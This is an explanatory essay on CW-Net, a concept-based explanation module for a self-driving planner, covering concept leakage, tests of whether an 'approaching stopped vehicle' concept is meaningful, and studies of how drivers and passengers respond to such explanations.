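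The planner's response to the end of a mapped lane or to the car's own speed could end up in ASV in the same way. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a stranger example, in which a model identifies people as male by storing the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

Much of a model's performance can depend on leaked information. Almudévar and colleagues chose sets of concepts that were insufficient to determine the shape of a pictured object. Standard concept models still identified the shape in 99.9% and 100% of cases on two sets of images. A version with the strictest penalty for storing anything except the concepts identified it in 24.9% and 30.1%. All of these models recognised the concepts perfectly, so checking concept accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

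### Measuring it

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two measures. The first compares what a concept's value reveals about the model's task with what the correct label reveals:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage. y is the correct answer to the task, cᵢ is the correct label for concept i, and ĉᵢ is the model's value for it. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer before the concept is known, and I is how much the concept reduces it. If the correct label removes 10% of the uncertainty and the model's value removes 35%, the score is 0.25. For CW-Net, y could be the trajectory that the original planner chose. The second measure, interconcept leakage, makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts.

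In one comparison, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that both recognised every concept and solved the task with an accuracy of 1.000. When they replaced the concept values with the correct labels, one model lost no accuracy, but the other fell 67 percentage points short of what a final layer trained on those labels could achieve. It fell short because it had relied on details of the values that the labels don't contain.

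They also found that removing concepts the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 types of model, and that a final layer too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. Leakage was also worse when training put little weight on the concept labels, and when the concept values could express more than the labels did.

CW-Net has at least two of these risk factors. Its concept labels are yes-or-no while its concept values are graded, and its list of concepts can hardly cover everything that affects a planner's choice among 146 trajectories. The concept loss has half the total weight in training, which gives some protection. But Parisini and colleagues found that putting more weight on the labels reduced leakage without eliminating it, and generally couldn't make up for missing concepts.

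A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to four kinds of concept model. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for concepts-task leakage, and the leakiest type scored 0.108. One type scored almost zero, but only because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. CW-Net's parallel variant could score low for a similar reason, since its concepts feed only the display.

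### Whether CW-Net leaks

Kenny and colleagues don't report either measure for CW-Net, but its 94% agreement with the original planner suggests that it leaks. Two smooth stops that end a metre apart will usually have the same correct label for every concept. To choose between them as the planner would, R′ must get information from the few concept values that is finer than their names describe, perhaps about speed or distance. This is an inference from the design, and no one has measured it.

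Some of that information may be harmless. If ASV rises steadily as the car nears a real stopped vehicle, the value contains more than a yes or no, but it is still about a stopped vehicle. Information about the trajectory itself would be more of a problem. If ASV partly measures how much a trajectory slows down, then saying that the car stopped because ASV was high is nearly circular.

The team could estimate how much R′ depends on the extra detail by rounding every value to 0 or 1, retraining R′, and measuring the agreement again. The names would account for most of the planner's choices if agreement fell from 94% to 90%, but for little if it fell to 20%.

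MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* describes a different precaution taken by another group at MIT. The group limits its image-recognition models to five concepts per prediction, which leaves less room for hidden information. It still lists leakage as a problem for future work.

Espinosa Zarlenga disputes the usual assumption that leakage is a defect to remove. When the list of concepts is incomplete, a model that uses only those concepts will perform badly, and its explanation will be incomplete too. In an experiment on bird species, a model that used only 22 concepts identified 48% of the birds correctly. A model that also used 500 unnamed values identified 73%, and it recognised the concepts about as well.

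The leaky model also used the concepts in much the same way as the strict one. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five values with the largest weights in each model. The two lists shared 4.3 entries on average, compared with 4.5 for two strict models that differed only in their random starting points. This overlap depended on training the leaky model to also give the right answer when its concept values were replaced with the correct ones. Without that training, the lists shared 2.0 entries.

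The argument applies well to CW-Net in one respect, because a version with no leakage would probably match the planner much less often, and a module that chooses different trajectories can't explain the planner's choices. But the bird model kept most of its extra information in separate, unnamed values, so its named values could stay close to their meanings. CW-Net has only one number per concept, so any extra information has to go into those numbers. Adding unnamed values would keep the named ones closer to their meanings, but R′ would then receive information that the display doesn't show, and the team would lose the guarantee that causal faithfulness depends on.

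### What a "hallucinated" vehicle could be

Tomov's word "hallucinating" could describe three different faults. In everyday use it suggests a false perception, which here would mean that the perception system had listed a vehicle that wasn't on the road. But Tomov attributes the fault to the planner, and the people in the car probably saw no such vehicle on the dashboard.

It could also mean that the planner's internal representation was wrong. In that case, the list of objects was correct, but E encoded the scene much as it encodes a real approach to a stopped vehicle, and the reward layer responded accordingly. This reading best fits both Tomov's account and the team's argument about poor separation.

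Or the planner may not have represented anything like a vehicle. It could have favoured a stop because of the lane layout, the car's speed or a lack of good alternatives, as in the case the team traced to the trajectory generator. C would then have given the stopping trajectory a high ASV value because stops and stopped vehicles occur together in its training data. The display would look the same even though the planner had not represented a vehicle.

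Causal faithfulness doesn't distinguish a false representation from a misleading label, because in both cases a high ASV value enters R′ and can affect the choice. Similarly, a smoke alarm set off by steam makes people leave the building even though it hasn't detected a fire.

Changing the list of objects would help separate them. Gerstenecker and colleagues used controlled changes of this kind to find false cues in their planner. Motional's engineers could take a recording made shortly before the stop, add a stopped vehicle to the list at various distances, and watch ASV for the same candidate trajectories. If ASV rose when they added the vehicle and fell as they placed it farther away, ASV would at least respond to vehicles. If ASV stayed high whatever they added or removed, the name would be wrong for that scene.

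They could also compare the zᵢ values from the cone drives with those from real approaches to stopped vehicles and from slow driving on clear roads. A false representation of a stopped vehicle should make the cone-drive values closer to those from the real approaches, even for a trajectory that keeps the car moving. Such a trajectory is needed because two stopping trajectories may have similar encodings only because both end in a stop.

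### Holding ASV low

Holding ASV low for every candidate in a recording of the cone drive would show whether R′ still selected slowing down. Only the first few changed choices would be very informative, because the car in the recording keeps slowing regardless of what R′ selects.

After that, only a simulation or a new drive to the same spot could show what would have happened. If the car still stopped there with ASV held low, then a high ASV value wasn't necessary for the stop, no matter how regularly it had peaked before. The first preprint reports no such test.

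The low value needs some care because R′ may respond oddly to an ASV of exactly 0 if C almost never produced one in training. Almudévar and colleagues describe a common workaround for concept models: using the 5th percentile of the values seen in practice to represent "absent". For the cone test, engineers could use a typical ASV value from a stretch of the course where the car drove normally.

They would also need comparisons, such as holding CLOSE low instead. If the car then drove on just as often, the stop would not depend on ASV in particular, and R′ might be sensitive to any unusual combination of values. If raising ASV made the car stop at a place where it normally keeps going, that would show that a high value can be enough to cause a stop, at least in that setting.

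Even a clear result would not establish that ASV represents an approaching stopped vehicle. Almudévar and colleagues point out that changing a concept's value also changes any other information it carries. If ASV contained a trace of the lane layout, holding it low would remove that too, and the car might drive on for that reason. The test would show that ASV's value affected the car's behavior. Whether that value had anything to do with vehicles would have to come from the changes to the object list.

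As a broader check, the team could give R′ the correct label for every concept in all of their labelled recordings and count how often it still chose the original planner's trajectory. Parisini and colleagues found that a drop in performance after this kind of replacement reliably indicates leakage in standard concept models, but the absence of a drop doesn't rule it out. For CW-Net, some drop is almost certain because many candidate trajectories would tie. The team would learn more from checking whether R′ still chose to stop in the right scenes, even if it didn't pick exactly the same stop.

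## Why the driver blamed the cone, and what the display changed

The safety driver's explanation was wrong, but it was a reasonable guess. The car stopped near a cone in plain view, and human drivers slow down for cones because they often mark roadworks or a closed lane. A learned planner can also acquire a fixed response to cones, as Gerstenecker and colleagues found when they rearranged a construction site in simulation. The other possible causes were much harder to see from the driver's seat, since a map error isn't visible on the road and a driver looking at an empty lane has no reason to suspect a stopped vehicle.

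### How people explain what a car does

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research on how people pick out causes. People tend to name something direct that varies with the outcome, such as a drunk driver as the cause of a crash. The cone looked like this kind of cause because the car kept stopping beside it. But the cone was there on every pass until the team removed it, so anything else fixed at that place, such as the lane layout or a vehicle parked nearby, coincided with the stops just as often.

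When people imagine how an event could have gone differently, they focus on conditions someone could have controlled. The cone was probably the easiest thing on the course to move, which made it a natural explanation for the braking and the simplest one to test.

People also explain complex systems by attributing goals and beliefs to them, a habit called the intentional stance. Gyevnar and colleagues tested whether people do this with self-driving cars. They showed 54 people short animations of driving scenes and asked them to explain what one of the cars did. Half read that the car was self-driving, and the other half read only that it was a car. Another 382 people then rated the explanations. Participants referred to mental states just as readily for a self-driving car as for a human driver. The more an explanation seemed to be about the car's goals, the better and more trustworthy the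 raters found it.

"The car stopped to keep clear of the cone" is an explanation of this kind. It seems complete because it gives the car a purpose that any careful driver would share. The planner had no such purpose and only scored trajectories. The raters in the experiment judged how good each explanation seemed, not whether it matched any car's software, so they would probably have rated the driver's explanation highly.

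An explanation that people like may also be less useful for predicting what happens next. Gyevnar and colleagues describe an experiment by Celar and Byrne with a simple algorithm that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some participants read what had caused the decision, such as drinking five units. Others read what would have changed it, such as drinking only three, and this helped people predict the algorithm's decisions better. The equivalent explanation for the car is that it would have stopped even without the cone. The team learned this from the removal test, since a concept probability on a display doesn't directly show what would happen if the scene changed.

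### Wrong mental models

The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) covers 59 studies of systems that steer a car and control its speed while the driver supervises. Drivers frequently overestimated how well these systems could handle bad conditions and complex situations, and they generally trusted a system more as they became familiar with it.

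Those studies mostly concern ordinary motorists, and Motional's safety driver had the training and experience to be more sceptical. But blaming the cone also made the planner look better than it was. Stopping for no visible reason is a more serious fault than being too cautious about a real cone, because a person watching the road cannot predict the next stop.

The two explanations lead to different expectations in other places:

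| Situation | If cones make the car stop | If the planner responds as it would to a stopped vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| The same spot without the cone | It drives on | It stops if something else there still raises ASV |
| A cone where the car normally drives on | It stops | It drives on unless the cone raises ASV |
| A clear road with no cones | It drives on | It may stop wherever ASV rises |
| Roadworks with a long row of cones | It stops repeatedly | The cones alone give no reason to expect a stop |

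The driver's mistake would matter most on a clear road, where an unexpected stop could lead to a rear-end collision. Engineers who accepted the driver's explanation might have added more scenes with cones to the training data, which would probably not have prevented this kind of stop.

The driver's explanation had one practical advantage, since a driver can see a cone from far away and prepare for it. The ASV explanation doesn't predict where the car will stop next, because nobody has identified what raised ASV at that spot. It gives the driver a warning to watch for, but in the cone tests the warning came only shortly before the stop.

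### The online study

Only a few people were in the car for the cone tests. To see whether CW-Net's explanations would change other people's minds, Kenny and colleagues recruited 120 people online and showed them videos of three events from the car tests, including the stop at the cone. One group received CW-Net's explanation of the events, and the other received a generic statement that the car had learned from human drivers, which was true but didn't explain any particular stop. Participants then rated on a 7-point scale how much they agreed with the safety driver's mistaken explanation.

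In the first preprint, agreement averaged 3.37 in the group with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 in the group with the generic sentence. The researchers express the difference as an effect size, Cohen's d, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread of answers within the groups:

d = (5.46 − 3.37) / s = 1.58

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how much people in the same group differed from one another. The formula implies that s was about 1.3 points, so the averages were roughly one and a half standard deviations apart. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.8 or more is large.

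We can also interpret d by picking one person at random from each group. If the ratings in both groups followed a bell curve, the person given the generic sentence would agree more with the driver about 87% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Chance does not plausibly explain the 2.09-point difference between the groups. If each group had 60 people, the margin of error would be about half a point either way.

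For the cone event alone, d was 1.04, which corresponds to 77% in the same comparison. The overall d was higher, at 1.58, but CW-Net's explanation may have worked just as well for the cone as for the other events. If every participant rated all three events and the team calculated the overall d from each person's average, the averaging would have reduced the spread between people, which raises d even when the gap between the groups stays the same. Three events that each had a d of 1.04 could produce an overall d of 1.58 if a person's ratings of different events were only weakly correlated, at about 0.15.

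People who saw the generic sentence gave the driver's explanation an average rating above 4, the midpoint of the 7-point scale, so they mostly accepted it. This supports the view that blaming the cone was a natural mistake, although these participants had just read the explanation they were rating. People who saw CW-Net's explanation gave an average rating slightly below the midpoint, so they tended to doubt the driver's explanation but did not reject it outright.

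### What the ratings could not show

The ratings didn't measure whether participants could predict what the car would do next, which a safety driver needs to know. Doubting a wrong explanation is useful, but someone could stop blaming the cone and still not know whether the car would stop there without it, or at the next empty stretch of lane. The team could have asked participants directly what would happen once the cone was gone.

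The generic sentence was also a weak comparison because, unlike CW-Net's explanation, it didn't offer a specific alternative to the driver's. People may agree less with one account simply because they have just read another. Participants may also have guessed that the researchers supplied a second explanation because they considered the first one wrong. A confident but false explanation, such as one blaming a fault in the map, might have lowered agreement too.

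Other research makes this a serious possibility. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in a system's explanations and believe them anyway. *A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that placebo explanations can have positive effects similar to those of real ones. Kenny and colleagues could have tested this possibility by giving a third group a specific but false explanation. If agreement with the driver had fallen just as far in that group, it would show that people easily give up one explanation for another, whether or not the new one is true.

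The two explanations for the cone event could both be true. Some participants may have read "approaching stopped vehicle", concluded that the planner had mistaken the cone for a vehicle, and reasonably continued to agree that the cone caused the stop.

Prediction is a better test than agreement because participants' answers can be checked against the car's next move, whichever explanation they saw. The researchers did not ask participants whether they agreed with the new explanation, and doing so would have been a problem because only one group had read it.

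### Later studies of prediction

Two later studies did test prediction, according to The Rundown. One took place online with nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. The other measured situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what is about to happen. It compared CW-Net's concepts with information about the car's speed and steering, using 99 participants who had passed attention checks. The researchers reported better prediction in both studies, including prediction of surprising events in the larger study.

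Speed and steering are a fairer comparison than the generic sentence because they give people real information about the car. But they mostly describe what the car is already doing, whereas a concept such as ASV can rise before the car slows. Some advantage for the concepts is therefore unsurprising, and how large it is would matter more than whether there is one.

The situational-awareness study used recordings of a human driving the car on public roads. CW-Net could still have calculated concepts for the trajectory the planner would have chosen, but the human controlled the car's actual movement. The Rundown's account doesn't specify whether participants had to predict the planner's trajectory or the car's actual movement. If it was the actual movement, the study partly tested how well the planner's concepts forecast human driving. They should do that fairly well in ordinary traffic, since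 the planner learned from human drivers, but in the cone stop the planner probably did something a human would not have done.

MIT AeroAstro reports that CW-Net also helped with prediction on the private track. The evidence there comes from very few people, but they were sitting in the moving car. Tomov writes that one of them, the safety driver, became more careful around the cyclist after noticing that the planner wasn't responding to it.

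None of these studies shows that CW-Net prevents crashes. To prevent a crash, it would have to help the driver predict the problem early enough to act, and the driver would then have to choose the right action. The Rundown calls the question of timing an important next step.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring this in a simulator, where 48 drivers supervised an automated car that sometimes failed to respond to a hazard and gave no alarm. A display projected onto the view ahead showed boxes around the objects the car had detected, its planned path for the next three to five seconds, both, or neither. When the car missed a pedestrian, the driver could notice that the box was absent or that the planned path ran straight into the person.

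The boxes improved the drivers' situational awareness most, while the planned path increased their trust most. The researchers' analysis suggests that the displays helped drivers take over by making them more aware of the situation. The result needs repeating with more people, because the experiment had eight combinations of display and lighting, with only six drivers in each if the researchers divided the drivers evenly.

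The planned path alone would also be a demanding comparison for CW-Net. At the cone, a line on the display that ended a few metres ahead would have shown the driver that the car was about to stop, with no concept to interpret, but it would not have shown why. CW-Net's concepts appear alongside the planned path, so the most useful experiment would show one group the path alone and another group the path with the concepts. Any advantage for the second group would have to come from the concepts. It would most likely appear in questions about unfamiliar places or about what the car would do beyond the next few seconds, because the path already shows what the car will do immediately.

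Wang and colleagues studied hazards that the car missed, but at the cone the car stopped when there was apparently no hazard. A driver needs to step in quickly when a car misses a pedestrian, but after an unnecessary stop the driver first has to be confident that the road is clear. A display showing "approaching stopped vehicle" could make a sensible person hesitate before pressing the accelerator.

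### Explanations that worry passengers

A passenger who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty road may conclude that the display is wrong, that the car is about to do something strange, or both. Kaufman and colleagues studied how people react to wrong explanations when the driving is good. They showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car and varied only the explanation, which was either correct, right about the car's action but wrong about the reason, or wrong about both.

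The car drove identically in all three versions, yet people rated its driving lower when the explanation was wrong. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a thesis that includes the study, gives average ratings for confidence in the driving of 5.16 with correct explanations, 3.68 with smaller errors, where only the reason was wrong, and 2.84 with larger ones. Nearly two-thirds of the drop came with the smaller errors. Each participant saw all three versions of a scene, which probably made the errors easier to notice than they would be on a real journey.

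These participants could check the explanations against the video, but CW-Net's explanations are harder to check. A passenger can see that there is no stopped vehicle ahead, but not whether the planner is responding as though there were one. In the cone case, losing some confidence in the driving would have been the correct reaction. But in the first preprint, most of the classifier's detections of ASV were wrong, so a passenger on an ordinary trip could lose confidence in a car that was driving well.

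Omeiza and colleagues found that exposing a car's errors can also make people anxious. They had 39 people ride as passengers in a virtual-reality driving simulator and listen to spoken explanations of what the car was doing. Some explanations were vague enough to hide every mistake by the perception system. Others were specific and could reveal, for example, that the car had mistaken a van for a bus. Passengers became more anxious when the specific explanations revealed such errors. But they felt no safer with vague explanations than with specific ones that exposed very few errors.

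The passengers in that experiment had no way to take control, so learning about a mistake gave them a reason to worry but no way to respond. A safety driver can slow the car or take over, and an engineer can investigate. Omeiza and colleagues recommend adapting explanations to the person who receives them. That is a good reason to show CW-Net's concept values to test staff but not to robotaxi passengers, at least while so many of the detections are wrong.

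### Reading a display while supervising a car

According to CW-Net's project page, as described by The Rundown, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a commercial display would have to avoid distracting them. A driver has to find the relevant concept, read its value, judge whether it is unusually high and compare it with the road. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 21 metres in one and a half seconds. Wang and colleagues left numerical confidence scores off their display because they expected the scores to demand too much of the drivers.

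The kind of information a display shows matters more than the amount. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) summarises several earlier experiments with displays in automated cars. Showing the car's own planned path increased trust, but showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental effort. Colouring the scene by type of object improved situational awareness without changing trust or effort. In another experiment, in-car displays that explained the car's future path improved the user experience, but adding explanations on a smartphone did not improve it further.

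Explaining both what the car is doing and why may be worth some extra effort. Kaufman and colleagues describe a study by Koo and colleagues in which drivers were safer when told both, although they preferred to hear only the reasons. Drivers' preferences are therefore a poor guide to what they need when supervising a car.

Sound could leave the driver's eyes free. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026) reports that added sound improved trust, understanding and the overall experience among 35 participants, 12 of whom were blind or visually impaired. The evidence for better situational awareness was weaker, because no difference between individual conditions held up after correction for multiple comparisons. Drivers may therefore feel better informed without being much more aware of the road. A voice that announced ASV whenever its value passed 0.5 would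 also give so many false alarms that drivers would probably learn to ignore it.

A more accurate display would create a different danger because drivers might rely on it too much. Kaufman and colleagues note that earlier experiments produced conflicting results on whether explanations reduce or increase over-reliance. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, links higher trust in automation with less attention to monitoring. If ASV rose before every unnecessary stop for several weeks, a safety driver might start to relax whenever it was low. But ASV could be low even when a backup system is about to stop the car or the planner has missed a hazard.

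In Motional's tests, a support engineer and a researcher rode in the car with the safety driver, which was a simple way to reduce both distraction and over-reliance. One of them could watch the concepts and suggest what to test next while the driver watched the road. A robotaxi passenger or the owner of a private car would have no such help.
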